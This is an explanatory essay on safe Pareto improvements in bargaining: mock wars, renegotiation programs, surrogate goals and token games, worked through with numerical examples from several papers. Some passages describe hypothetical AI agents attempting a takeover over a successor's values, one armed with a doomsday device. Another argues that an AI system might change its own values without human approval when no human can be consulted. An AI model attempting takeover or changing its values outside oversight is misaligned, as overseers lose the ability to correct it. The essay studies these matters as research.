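*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) identifies three obstacles to agreements of this kind. The parties may have no idea how they would otherwise have bargained, they may disagree about it, and each may have a reason to misreport what they believe. For example, Bob gains by claiming to be sure of 80 units even if he isn't.

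Now suppose the mediator proposes only that a clash should leave each of them with 45 units instead of 10. Bob's expected payoff rises from 73 to 76.5, and Ann's rises from 46 to 49.5. Each gains unless they are certain there will be no clash, and even then they lose nothing. They don't need to reveal their beliefs or agree on a fair split.

The condition that "everything else should stay the same" is essential because Bob could lose if a less harmful failure made Ann less willing to yield, the same risk as in Yudkowsky's proposal to meet at a worse deal. The parties therefore have to make the same demands and concessions they would have made if failure were still as harmful. DiGiovanni points out that an SPI of this kind neither raises anyone's demands, which would make conflict more likely, nor lowers them, which would make that party easier to exploit. This doesn't settle whether the parties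 have good reason to join such a scheme.

### Mock wars

Suppose Ann and Bob can simulate their war with the same even odds, at a cost of 5 units each instead of 40. They could commit to the following procedure:

1. Each makes the demand they would have made anyway.
2. If the demands are compatible, they carry out the deal.
3. If the demands clash, they run the simulation instead of fighting.
4. The winner of the simulation takes all 100 units, and the loser doesn't resist.

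After a clash, each now expects 50 − 5 = 45 units. The table gives average payoffs, with Ann's first.

| Ann's demand | Bob's demand | With a real war | With a mock war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 20, 80 | 20, 80 |
| 50 | 80 | 10, 10 | 45, 45 |

The winner of a mock war ends up with 95 units and the loser with −5, compared with 60 and −40 after a real war. If the simulation always picked the side that would have won the real war, both sides would be 35 units better off whatever the outcome. If it only gets the odds right, each side is better off only on average, and one may lose a simulation of a war it would have won.

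The odds don't have to be exactly right either. Each percentage point by which the simulation understates Bob's chances lowers his average gain by one unit, so he still gains on average unless it understates them by more than 35 points.

The earlier war game was a bet between people who disagreed about who would win. Here the mock war replaces a fight caused by incompatible demands, and Ann and Bob may agree about the odds.

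DiGiovanni mentions two historical precedents for SPIs, single combat and "counting coup", but warns that they differ from SPIs in important ways. In single combat, one champion from each army fights so that the others don't have to. Among peoples of the North American Plains, a warrior could count coup by touching an enemy and getting away, which brought him honour without killing anyone.

A duel between champions is a poor simulation of a battle. If Bob's army had a 90% chance of winning, he would expect 50 units from a war but only 45 from an evenly matched duel, after subtracting the 5 he would lose by holding it. The duel would spare many lives, but it wouldn't be a safe improvement for him. The losing army might also fight anyway, since often little more than honour held it to the result. Counting coup resembles a mock war even less, because it mainly earned a warrior prestige and generally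 didn't decide who got disputed land.

### Renegotiation programs

DiGiovanni treats the mock war as one case of a more general method. A renegotiation program keeps its original demands but, if they clash, proposes an outcome better for both than conflict, provided the other party does likewise. If a party's original program is *p*<sub>A</sub>, the renegotiation version works like this:

1. It reads the other party's program. If that isn't a renegotiation program, it does whatever *p*<sub>A</sub> would do.
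2. If the other program is a renegotiation program, it still makes the demand that *p*<sub>A</sub> would make, and carries out the deal if the demands are compatible.
3. If the demands clash, it proposes one or more outcomes that both parties would prefer to the conflict.
4. If the two programs' proposals match, it carries out the matching outcome. Otherwise the conflict goes ahead.

In DiGiovanni's example, two agents negotiate over which values to give a successor, and each will attempt a takeover if they can't agree. They submit their programs to a central server at the same time. The fair-minded agent's original program always demands a 50% share for its own values. The hawkish agent's original program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if the other refuses, so the two programs together end in disaster.

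The renegotiation versions make the same demands as the original programs, 50% and 80%. When the demands clash, each version proposes that both agents attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. The proposals match, so the agents fight for control but nobody triggers the device. If only one agent had used a renegotiation program, that program would have acted like the original, and the device would have gone off.

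The hawkish agent also keeps whatever bargaining power the device gave it. If the other agent's original program would have accepted 20% to avoid the device, its renegotiation version would too, even though a clash is now much less dangerous.

Replacing both programs in this way is an SPI whatever the original programs were. If the original demands were compatible, the deal is the same, and if they clashed, the parties get either the original conflict or an outcome both prefer. But the original programs may read code, and one like McAfee's would reject a renegotiation program because the codes don't match. Each renegotiation program therefore has to start from what the two original programs would have done against each other.

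*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) defines SPIs generally, as transformations of the parties' strategies. Earlier work focused on people who delegate a game and can't estimate how their delegates will play it.

### Surrogate goals

In a threat, one party proposes to harm the other unless it gets its way. An agent can adopt a surrogate goal, an added goal that gives threateners a less harmful target than its original goal.

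Suppose an AI system bargains for Ann, and Bob threatens to burn her woodland unless the system hands over 30 units. If he burned it, Bob would lose 10 units and Ann would lose 50. Ann gives her system a second goal of keeping a worthless heap of gravel intact. Bob would lose 9 units by scattering the gravel, and Ann wouldn't mind. But she designs the system to give in to a threat against the gravel 60% of the time, exactly as often as it would to a threat against the woodland.

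| | Threat to the woodland | Threat to the gravel |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's demand | 30 | 30 |
| Chance that Ann's system gives way | 60% | 60% |
| Bob's cost if he carries out the threat | 10 | 9 |
| Ann's loss if he carries out the threat | 50 | 0 |
| Bob's average result | 14 | 14.4 |
| Ann's average result | −38 | −18 |

Bob gets an average of 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 10 = 14 if he threatens the woodland and 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 9 = 14.4 if he threatens the gravel. He so prefers to threaten the gravel, and Ann is 20 units better off. She hands over units as often as before, but when her system refuses, Bob scatters gravel instead of burning trees.

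Bob doesn't have to sign anything, because threatening the gravel is in his own interest. But he does have to believe that the system will take that threat as seriously as a threat to the woodland. If he thinks it will give in only 58% of the time, threatening the gravel is worth 13.6 units to him, and he goes back to threatening the woodland. Ann could get him to threaten a surrogate again by choosing one that he would lose less than about 8.1 units by attacking. DiGiovanni suggests compensating threateners like this when they can't be completely sure how the system will respond.

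Ann doesn't have to change the system's goals. The system only needs to concede equally often to both threats, a policy DiGiovanni calls concession equivalence. He calls the result an approximate SPI because Bob may demand very slightly more if he would lose less by carrying out the threat. This effect stays small if the difference in his losses is tiny.

### Oesterheld and Conitzer's Demand Game

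The term "safe Pareto improvement" comes from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). In the paper's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide what to do, because it trusts the commission's judgement more than its own.

Each country chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to have an army. If only one country has an army, it can invade the other. The table gives the payoffs, with Aliceland's first.

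| | Bobbesia: demand, army | Bobbesia: refrain, army | Bobbesia: demand, no army | Bobbesia: refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army, whatever the other does. Both commissions will therefore raise armies, and only the four outcomes in the top left remain. These form a game of Chicken in which war is worth −3 to each country. The parliaments don't know how their commissions will play it.

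The parliaments can still improve on this by jointly giving the commissions new instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, and both must treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the matching one, since a country that disarmed alone would invite an invasion. The commissions now play this game:

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
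|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 (really 1, 1) | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

To show that this is safe, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the commissions:

- They never choose a strictly dominated option (one that is worse than some other option whatever the other side does), and removing such an option doesn't change how they play.
- If two games have no dominated options left and are isomorphic, they play them in corresponding ways. Games are isomorphic if they differ only in the names of the options and the scale on which each player's payoffs are measured.

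The new game is isomorphic to the armed one, so a commission will demand the desert without an army exactly when it would have demanded it with one. Only the payoffs for war change, because war becomes a harmless stand-off worth 1 to each country instead of −3.

The parliaments don't have to estimate how likely war was. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war happens one time in 16. Compared with that, the new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. If war had been more likely, the countries would gain more.

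Oesterheld and Conitzer's main theorem generalises this argument. Suppose we match each outcome the delegates might reach in the original game with the outcomes they might then reach in the new one. The new game is an SPI exactly when, in some such matching, every new outcome is at least as good for every player as the old one it replaces. The players don't need probabilities to use the theorem, but they still need a reliable link between how their delegates would play the two games.

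Finding an SPI can be difficult. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether a game has one that follows from their two assumptions is NP-complete, even with two players. People can check a proposed SPI quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every large game. The hard part is matching the surviving options with other options in the original game so that every combination improves. If only a few options survive, as in the Demand Game, a computer can try the possible matches.

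The assumption about isomorphic games is the more questionable of the two. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that labels and context can affect how people play, as Schelling argued, but they set this aside. In the Demand Game, a commission might be bolder if a clash meant losing a bonus instead of starting a war. Suppose Aliceland's commission would refrain in the armed game but demand the desert in the new one, while Bobbesia's would refrain in both. Bobbesia then gets 0 instead of 1, so the new instructions leave it worse off.

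*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the same reasoning to an outsider, such as a friend of both players, who has to choose which of two games the players will play.

### Doing without delegates

A parliament can pay its commission according to an altered table of payoffs, but it can't easily prove that the commission cares about those payoffs. People who bargain for themselves can't decide to dislike a stand-off as much as a war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore looked for SPIs that rely only on promises about behaviour, because others can check afterwards whether those promises were kept.

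The simplest such commitment is a promise not to use some option. Suppose Ann and Bob are negotiating a contract, and each can make a low, medium or high demand. Ann is a lawyer and can hide loopholes in the fine print, so Bob insists on a simple contract, which is less useful to both. If Ann credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob has no reason to insist on a simple contract. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's payoff table, this raises Ann's and Bob's payoffs by 1 each, whatever they demand. They can still disagree about how much each should get, and high demands can prevent a favourable deal.

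Their other main method is the token game, in which the parties first write their moves on paper and reveal them at the same time. The moves mean nothing in themselves, but the parties have committed to act in the real dispute according to the result.

In their example, melting ice opens a seaway between two countries. Each can claim the disputed part by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy. Each could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters, but by default neither does, because doing so alone would provoke international outrage. If both claimed the whole seaway and only one sent its navy, that country would get 8 and the other −1. This total of 7 is higher than the total of 5 they get when one country wins the disputed part, and the token game uses this difference.

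| Moves | Default payoffs | Token game payoffs | What the countries then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | Share the disputed part with probability 0.2; otherwise toss a coin for who wins the whole seaway |
| First sends navy, second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | The first wins the whole seaway with probability 2/3, the second with probability 1/3 |
| First announces, second sends navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | The same, with the countries reversed |
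| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Toss a coin between sharing the disputed part and fighting over it |

Suppose each country expects to send its navy while the other announces. Each then expects a payoff of 5, but no single agreement can give both more than 3.5. They can still agree to the token game, because it gives each of them at least as much in every row. The lotteries improve results only on average, so a country may still regret a particular draw.

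In the token game, the countries keep an even chance of a naval war after both have written "navy" because they choose their own moves and care about the real payoffs. If a clash gave each of them 2, sending the navy would be much less risky, and they might play quite differently. The parliaments in the Demand Game could make a clash harmless because they told their commissions to fear it anyway. In the token game, every payoff *v* instead becomes 0.6*v* + 2, which keeps the game isomorphic to the original and makes a clash less bad but still the worst result.

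This requirement also means that some disputes have no token game of this kind. If an outcome is already efficient, the token game must leave its payoffs unchanged, because neither party can gain without the other losing. In Ann and Bob's first game of Chicken, if only one player holds out, that player gets 70 and the other gets 30. Both of these outcomes are efficient, so for each player 30 must stay 30 and 70 must stay 70. The only rescaling that keeps both numbers fixed leaves every payoff unchanged, so a clash still gives each of them 10. Sauerberg and Oesterheld proved that a computer can quickly determine whether a game has an SPI of this kind.

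*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* extends the method to some games of Chicken by allowing payments. In one example, the first driver gets 6 and the second gets 1 if the first wins, while the first gets 1 and the second gets 5 if the second wins. The drivers play a token game. If the second driver wins it, they let the first driver win the real game, and the first pays the second 4. The second driver still ends up with 5, and the first gets 2 instead of 1.

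If both drivers get 5 for winning, payments between them no longer help, but a payment from an outsider can. Suppose the loser gets 1, each gets 3 if both swerve, and each gets −9 in a crash. The drivers promise the outsider that they will never really crash. If they clash in the token game, they will take a result worth 6 in total and pay the outsider 24, which leaves each with −9, as in a crash. An outsider who thinks a clash has a 1 in 36 chance should pay up to 2/3 of a unit for this promise. The drivers split this payment, so each is up to 1/3 better off whatever happens. A clash still hurts them almost as much as before, but the outsider receives the 24 units that a crash would have destroyed.

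Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods, though not the sale to an outsider, on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing payments in token games made SPIs much more common and increased the average gain. But real disputes don't have random payoffs, so the results are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often any would help in practice.

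### The disagreement remains

None of these commitments gives Ann and Bob a reason to change their minds about what is fair. After a mock war, Ann can still think that Bob's demand for 80 units was too high, and they may make the same incompatible demands in their next dispute. The fair-minded and hawkish agents still fight over their successor's values. If Ann gives in and accepts 20 units, an SPI that preserves their demands leaves her with 20, even if that is unfair.

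Parties who agree on what would happen without a deal can sometimes do better than an SPI allows. Suppose that in another game Oesterheld and Conitzer describe, the delegates are equally likely to reach a result worth 4 to the first player and 0 to the second, or the reverse. Each player then averages 2. A third result would give both players 3, but the delegates won't choose it because each has a better option whatever the other does. If the players agreed on the odds, both would be willing to commit to the third result. No SPI can produce it, because the player who would have got 4 would end up with less, so the players would have to give up the guarantee that neither loses.

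## Whether each party would adopt such a commitment

For any fixed set of demands, a mock war harms Ann and Bob less than a real one, so it is better ex post. But each has to decide ex ante whether to sign up, and signing up may change what the other demands. DiGiovanni describes three risks that could make a party refuse: others who take part may demand more because failure would harm them less, others who stay out may bargain harder against anyone who takes part, and parties who all want an improvement may insist on different ones.

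### Higher demands when failure is cheap

Suppose Bob can demand either 50 of the 100 units, which he is sure to get, or 80. If he demands 80, Ann either backs down and accepts 20, or holds out for 50 and they fight. A real war is worth 10 units to him on average, so he demands 80 only if he thinks Ann is more than 57% likely to back down. With a mock war worth 45 units to him instead, he demands 80 if he thinks she is more than 14% likely to back down.

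Suppose Bob thinks there is a 30% chance that Ann will back down. Without the mock war he asks for 50, and Ann gets 50. With it he asks for 80, which has an expected value to him of 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 45 = 55.5. Ann then gets 45 if she holds out and 20 if she backs down, so she would have done better to refuse the mock war. The mock war is still an SPI, because it does at least as well as the real war for every pair of demands. Ann is worse off because it gave Bob a reason to raise his demand. Insurers call this effect moral hazard, as when a driver with full cover takes less care.

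Ann can protect herself by taking part only if Bob demands no more than he would have if she had refused, provided she can verify this.

Surrogate goals carry a milder form of this risk. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) points out that a surrogate weakens the target's bargaining position if the threatener would lose less by attacking it than by attacking the original, and uses Nash's rule to estimate how much. If Bob burned Ann's woodland, for example, she would lose 50 units and he would lose 10. If his threat to do so is fully credible, under Nash's rule Ann pays him 20 units to drop it, which leaves each of them 30 units better off than if he carried it out. Bob would lose only 9 units by scattering the gravel, and Ann's system treats the gravel as if it were worth 50, so the payment rises to 20.5. If he would lose nothing by scattering it, the payment would be 25. Paying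 an extra half unit to move the threat away from the woodland is a small sacrifice, but Ann could lose a good deal if Bob would lose very little by attacking the surrogate.

### Harder bargaining by those who stay out

Suppose Bob will never agree to a mock war, but can see which of his opponents have offered one. He may guess that people who make the offer are afraid of war. If he thinks opponents who offer mock wars are 70% likely to accept 20 units and other opponents are 40% likely to, he will ask for 80 from those who offer and 50 from the rest. If Ann has made the offer and holds out for 50, she gets a real war, which is worth 10 units to her. Without the offer, she would have had 50.

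She can't prevent this by attaching conditions to the mock war, since Bob isn't taking part in it. She has to believe that he won't read her offer as weakness. He has no good reason to, because against an outsider a renegotiation program does whatever her original program would have done. But Bob has to examine her program closely enough to see this, and he may prefer to judge it by its label.

### Insisting on different improvements

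Even if Ann and Bob both use renegotiation programs, they may not agree on what should replace the war. After incompatible demands of 50 and 80, Ann's program proposes the mock war, worth 45 units to each. Bob's program proposes 70 units for him and 25 for Ann. Either proposal would give both of them more than the 10 units each gets from the real war, but each program accepts only its own proposal, so the war goes ahead. Oesterheld and Conitzer named this the SPI selection problem. The parties have to bargain over what replaces the war, and their ideas of fairness can conflict there as they did over the original 100 units.

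Proposing a range of outcomes makes a clash less likely. Suppose Ann's program accepts any replacement for the war that is better for both parties and gives Bob at most 45. Bob's program accepts any replacement that is better for both and gives Ann at most 25. Both programs then accept 25 for Ann and 45 for Bob. Like Yudkowsky's proposed lists of worsening deals, this outcome wastes some value, in this case 30 units, but it is much better than the war. The example doesn't yet explain why Ann would include outcomes she dislikes in her range.

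### Programs that renegotiate over sets

DiGiovanni and colleagues tried to show that self-interested players would choose compatible ranges without first agreeing to do so. In their setting, two players who know each other's payoffs simultaneously submit programs that can read each other. Each player chooses the best program given their beliefs about what the other will submit, and those beliefs may be badly wrong. They call the result a subjective equilibrium. This is a more realistic starting point than a Nash equilibrium, since mistaken beliefs about the other side cause many of the clashes that SPIs are meant to soften.

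The paper's main example is a Scheduling Game, in which two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. The first principal gets 3 from a meeting in slot 1 and 1 from a meeting in slot 2, and the second gets the reverse. Each gets 1 from a meeting in slot 3 and 0 if they don't meet. If each assistant expects the other to yield to an inflexible demand, each demands its own principal's favourite slot, and the meeting doesn't happen.

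The players could avoid this by using what the paper calls conditional set-valued renegotiation programs. Each of these keeps its owner's original program as a default. If the two defaults clash, each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, all at least as good for both players as the default result. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. Otherwise, the default result stands.

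Each program's set can depend on how the other program chooses its own, so a player can make a concession to some opponents but not others. Suppose the first player considers adding slot 3 to her set. This would gain her 1 against an opponent with whom she would otherwise reach no agreement. But another opponent might have agreed to a lottery worth 2 to her and 0.8 to him, and adding slot 3 might make the selection rule pick it instead. With a conditional set, she can offer slot 3 to the first opponent and withhold it from the second.

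Both programs need the same selection rule. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the players have no reason to bargain over which rule to use, because they can get any given result under any rule by adjusting their sets. They only have to pick the same one, much as they have to write in a programming language that both programs can read. The argument holds if each player expects the other to bargain equally hard under every rule.

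### How high the floor is

The paper's main theorem concerns a floor called the Pareto meet minimum, which is each player's lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes. In the Scheduling Game, this is 1 for each player, compared with 0 if they fail to meet.

Ann and Bob's first game of Chicken shows how the players reach the floor. The efficient outcomes give them 50 units each, or 30 to one and 70 to the other, and a clash gives them 10 each, so the floor is 30 each. Suppose both hold out and their programs have found no other way to avoid the clash. Ann adds to her set every outcome that gives Bob exactly 30 and her at least 30. Bob adds every outcome that gives Ann exactly 30 and him at least 30. The only outcome they both add is 30 each, which Ann and Bob could produce by tossing a coin between an equal split and a clash.

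Ann can safely make this offer because Bob gets no more from it than he would by yielding to her demand for 70, so he has no reason to hold out for it. If she offered him 40 after a clash, holding out would become more attractive to him than yielding, and he might refuse outcomes he would otherwise have accepted.

The proof assumes that each player is certain of two things. First, a program that never renegotiates will treat a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat that program's default, so it won't punish the willingness to renegotiate. Second, if the player adds the outcomes just described to their own set, the other player's set will stay the same or gain outcomes of the same kind. The proof also requires that if the players add outcomes at least as good for both as the one the selection rule would have picked, the rule's new choice is also at least as good for both.

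Under these assumptions, a player never expects to lose by adding the outcomes, and if both players add them, each gets at least the floor. The players do not need to agree about fairness or have accurate beliefs about each other's demands. But the theorem does not show that a player expects to gain by adding the outcomes, so DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that a player who expects to do equally well either way will accept more outcomes. A player who broke ties the other way could leave them out without miscalculating.

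The floor may also be much lower than it first appears. The paper defines it by each party's worst efficient outcome, whatever the parties demand. If Ann and Bob can divide the 100 units in any way, the worst efficient outcome for each party gives that party nothing. In his 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni instead describes the result as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. If Ann demands 50 and Bob demands 80, that would mean at least 20 units for Ann and 50 for Bob.

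| Deals available | Ann's floor | Bob's floor |
|---|---|---|
| Only 50–50 and 20–80 (Ann's share first) | 20 | 50 |
| Any split that gives each at least 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Any split at all | 0 | 0 |

When every split is possible, the theorem doesn't help Ann and Bob, because a real war already gives them 10 units each on average. If the war were so destructive that each expected to lose 50 units, the theorem would help by bringing them both up to at least 0. So it mainly protects against conflicts so destructive that both sides would give up everything in dispute to avoid them. The mock war would give each of them 45 units, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they would settle on it.

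Repeated renegotiation may not take them much higher. DiGiovanni and colleagues considered players who renegotiate for many rounds and must improve on the previous result each time. In the game of Chicken, Ann might expect Bob to eventually accept an outcome that gives her nearly 70 units if she concedes only a tiny amount each round. If Bob expects the same of Ann, both concede tiny amounts and finish barely above 30. They proved that this can happen with any number of rounds.

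### Which assumptions are in doubt

The 2026 agenda lists several of the paper's assumptions as needing further work. The paper assumes that the players commit independently and at the same time, but in practice Bob might announce his commitment first to influence Ann's. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core of the argument holds without simultaneous commitment, but says that it needs a more careful check. More speculatively, advanced AI systems might respond to the beliefs or decision theory that led to a commitment as well as to the commitment itself, which the existing analysis doesn't cover.

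Another doubt is whether Bob would study the details of Ann's program before setting his demand, as the argument that nobody would punish renegotiation assumes. He might instead go by a crude fact, such as whether she uses SPIs at all, because he fears that a policy sensitive to details would be easy to exploit. He would then be like the Bob who stays out and demands 80 from anyone who offers a mock war. The agenda does not yet resolve this problem, but it includes a plan to study how much it weakens the results.

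Lukas Finnveden, who also works on SPIs, found a problem in the programs themselves. The added outcomes are available to any program of the right kind, even one that has become more aggressive in renegotiation because it expects them. Suppose Bob could settle for 50 units in renegotiation but is considering accepting only the outcome that gives him 70. If Ann's refusal would leave him with 10, holding out is worthwhile only if he thinks she is more than two-thirds likely to agree. If her fallback guarantees him 30, that threshold drops to one half. The paper's second belief assumption rules out Bob becoming more aggressive in response to the fallback, but Finnveden's example gives him a motive to do so. DiGiovanni accepts that the program needs changing. The apparent remedy is for Ann to offer the fallback only if Bob hasn't become more aggressive because of it. DiGiovanni thinks this is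 straightforward but hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

The remedy relies more heavily on another assumption, that the parties can verify what each other's programs would have done in different circumstances. Ann has to know what Bob would have accepted if she had offered no fallback. She can test this by running his code against a different version of her own if both programs are short, but she might have no comparable test if Bob is a government or a large neural network. DiGiovanni wants to find out whether surrogate goals could avoid this problem. If Bob hands all his decisions to an AI system that has a surrogate goal, Ann might need to verify only that the system has that goal. She could then rely on the system's interest in avoiding threats to keep its demands moderate.

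### What counts as the same demand

Parties who agree not to demand more because of an SPI must specify a baseline for those demands. DiGiovanni distinguishes two standards. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other party had not taken part in the SPI. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the other party would not take part.

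An agent can meet the first standard and violate the second. Suppose Bob has to fix his demand before he learns whether Ann has agreed to the mock war. He thinks she is 90% likely to have agreed, so he expects a clash to give him 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 10 = 41.5 units. He also thinks she is 60% likely to accept a demand for 60. Asking for 60 therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 41.5 = 52.6, so he prefers it to a safe 50.

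| What Bob believes when he fixes his demand | What Ann does | Bob's demand |
|---|---|---|
| She will probably take part | Takes part | 60 |
| She will probably take part | Stays out | 60 |
| She will not take part | Stays out | 50 |

Bob satisfies participation independence because his demand is the same in the first two rows, so Ann can't lower it by refusing at the last moment. But he violates foreknowledge independence. If he had known from the start that she would refuse, asking for 60 would have been worth only 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40 units to him, and he would have asked for 50.

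The argument for participation independence is that if Bob satisfies it, agreeing to the mock war leaves Ann's bargaining position no worse than refusing would. It holds automatically in the simultaneous setting that DiGiovanni and colleagues studied, because Bob can't respond to a decision he hasn't seen. The argument for foreknowledge independence is less settled, though some researchers think it important. If a developer builds an AI system that satisfies it and nobody else adopts SPIs, the system will make the same demands as it would have made without them, so the developer has not made war more likely. In the table's second row, Bob makes war more likely by demanding 60 when Ann would fight a real war if they clashed.

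Vojtech Kovarik's main objection to SPIs concerns the same problem over a longer period. He argues that the usual framing is unrealistic because it requires everyone to behave as if SPIs had never been invented. In his example, a merchant caravan ambushed by armed bandits gets 3 if it gives in and −2 if it resists, so caravans give in. Suppose the bandits then agree to come unarmed, and the caravans agree to respond as if the bandits were still armed. A caravan now gets 4 by giving in and 9 by resisting.

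The scheme can break down even if every caravan keeps its promise. Merchants who happen to send stubborn caravans earn more, so other merchants copy them, and eventually most caravans resist every demand, whether or not it is backed by weapons. Few people would mind if the bandits then gave up and became farmers. But Kovarik also considers rangers who keep the road clear of monsters in return for a share of the goods. If the caravans stop paying, the rangers leave and the merchants have to abandon the route, so both sides end up worse off than when the caravans gave in.

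Oesterheld, who came up with the idea of surrogate goals, agrees that this can happen. If he expected an AI system with a surrogate goal to manage his resources in 20 years, he might make other decisions more aggressively in the meantime, such as how to train it. But he thinks this is avoidable in many cases. An agent that changes its goals immediately will make all its later decisions with the new goals. Two people in a single dispute could each send a lawyer whose contract pays according to the altered payoffs, which gives the lawyers a reason to ignore private requests to be tough. Oesterheld acknowledges that the two people might still hire tougher lawyers than they otherwise would have. Kovarik's example seems most worrying for companies that send out many AI systems over a long period and keep the ones that bring in the most, since competition could then raise demands without anyone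 choosing to raise them.

### Better than the default, but not than everything else

Oesterheld has raised a separate difficulty, which he calls a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. The original theory compares playing an improved version of a game only with playing the game in the usual way, not with everything else the parties could do.

In the Demand Game between Aliceland and Bobbesia, each country averages 1 in the symmetric equilibrium under the new instructions. But suppose Aliceland's parliament can also bind its commission to demand the desert with an army, and let Bobbesia know. Bobbesia's commission would then do best to refrain, and Aliceland would get 2. The SPI is better for Aliceland than the original game, but that gives it no reason to prefer the SPI to this commitment. If Bobbesia's parliament reasons the same way, the countries are back in a commitment race.

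DiGiovanni suggests closing the gap with a transformation that improves on every program a party might use, not just on a default. If Aliceland is tempted by an unconditional demand, it can submit a renegotiation program with that demand as its default. Aliceland still makes the demand, and still gets 2 if Bobbesia refrains, but the program limits the damage if Bobbesia has made the same demand. The paper on renegotiation programs aims at this more general improvement, so its theorem has to address whether each party would choose the improved program ex ante, and that step relies on the doubtful assumptions about beliefs.

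Oesterheld suggests that an agent adopt a surrogate goal before considering other commitments. If Ann decides how stubborn her system should be when she knows that only gravel is at risk, she will want it to be very stubborn. Bob will expect this and go back to threatening the woodland. If she first gives the system a real concern for the gravel and then lets it decide, it will have as much reason for caution as she had before.

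### How much the parties must share

Ann and Bob can use renegotiation programs without agreeing on what is fair, but they must share some technical standards. Each program must be able to read the other and recognise it as a renegotiation program, and both must use the same selection rule. The parties also have to know each other's payoffs, though DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that they could extend their results to private information. The most demanding requirement is that each party believe its willingness to renegotiate will not lead the other to bargain harder. Parties who deal with each other often might form that belief from experience. Two AI systems that meet once, in a dispute unlike any before it, would have to form it by reading each other's code.

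A mock war also requires Ann and Bob to trust the simulation and each other's promise not to fight afterwards. A surrogate goal needs no agreement from Bob, but the two sides still need similar information. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits Tobias Baumann with coining the term in 2017. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann names private information as one of two key obstacles. He writes that in most settings, one side or the other won't know exactly how attractive threats against the surrogate are compared with threats against the original goal. Ann may believe that scattering her gravel would cost Bob 9 units when it would really cost him 12. If her system gives way 60% of the time, threatening the gravel is worth 13.2 units to Bob and threatening the woodland is worth 14, so he would still threaten the woodland. If scattering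 the gravel really cost him 2, Ann would pay him 24 units under Nash's rule instead of 20.

Whether a party would commit also depends on its decision theory. In the proof, Ann's beliefs about Bob's program stay the same whichever program she chooses, which is how a causal theorist treats a choice made at the same time as her own. An evidential theorist might think that Bob will choose as she does, and would then have less reason to demand more because of the mock war. Each would get 45 units from the mock war if both asked for 60, but 50 if both asked for 50, so she would keep to 50 even though failure had become less harmful. But if she thought that Bob had predicted her choice and adapted to it, she might demand more than a causal theorist would. The parties need not share a theory, but each has to expect that the other's theory will not lead it to punish renegotiation. DiGiovanni lists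 the effect of such attitudes as an open question. He also notes that these attitudes may not correct themselves as systems improve, so the views of early systems and their developers could influence whether much later systems use SPIs.

### Commitments that rule out a later improvement

DiGiovanni expects that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophic conflict will probably use SPIs without special encouragement. He still works on them because he thinks this is far from certain, and because an early mistake could permanently remove the option. In one of his examples, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource. Each learns of the other's commitment only after a delay, so both may commit before finding out that the other has done so. Each could add a condition that cancels the demand after a clash, but may leave it out for fear of being exploited.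 If the commitments don't allow renegotiation, the successors have to carry out the conflict even if both would prefer a mock war.

A sensible safety rule could have a similar effect. Developers who worry about losing control of an AI system might forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal, even to prevent something worse. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult a human. He thinks this would add little risk, though the developers would have to define the exception narrowly enough that a system couldn't pass off another change of values as a surrogate goal.

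Other commitments leave an SPI available but remove the reason to agree to it. If Ann's system has already fixed its policy on threats, Bob may no longer trust a surrogate goal that she adds afterwards. And if SPIs are harder to agree on once one party has committed, a developer who waits too long could lose the chance because a rival commits first. This adds to the Center on Long-Term Risk's case for agreeing early, while developers still don't know which arrangement would favour them. It also means a general rule against early commitments would be a mistake, because some of the commitments that make SPIs possible may have to be made first.

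The 2026 agenda includes a plan to test whether current language models would make such mistakes. The tests look for models that

- endorse a commitment that could rule out an SPI, including when a user asks for one;
- fail to suggest an SPI where it is clearly advisable;
- misunderstand what an SPI is, even with an explanation in front of them;
- turn one down because of a plain error about the other side's incentives;
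- are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute;
- commit to something in a high-stakes negotiation without looking into alternatives, though they have the time and tools to do so.

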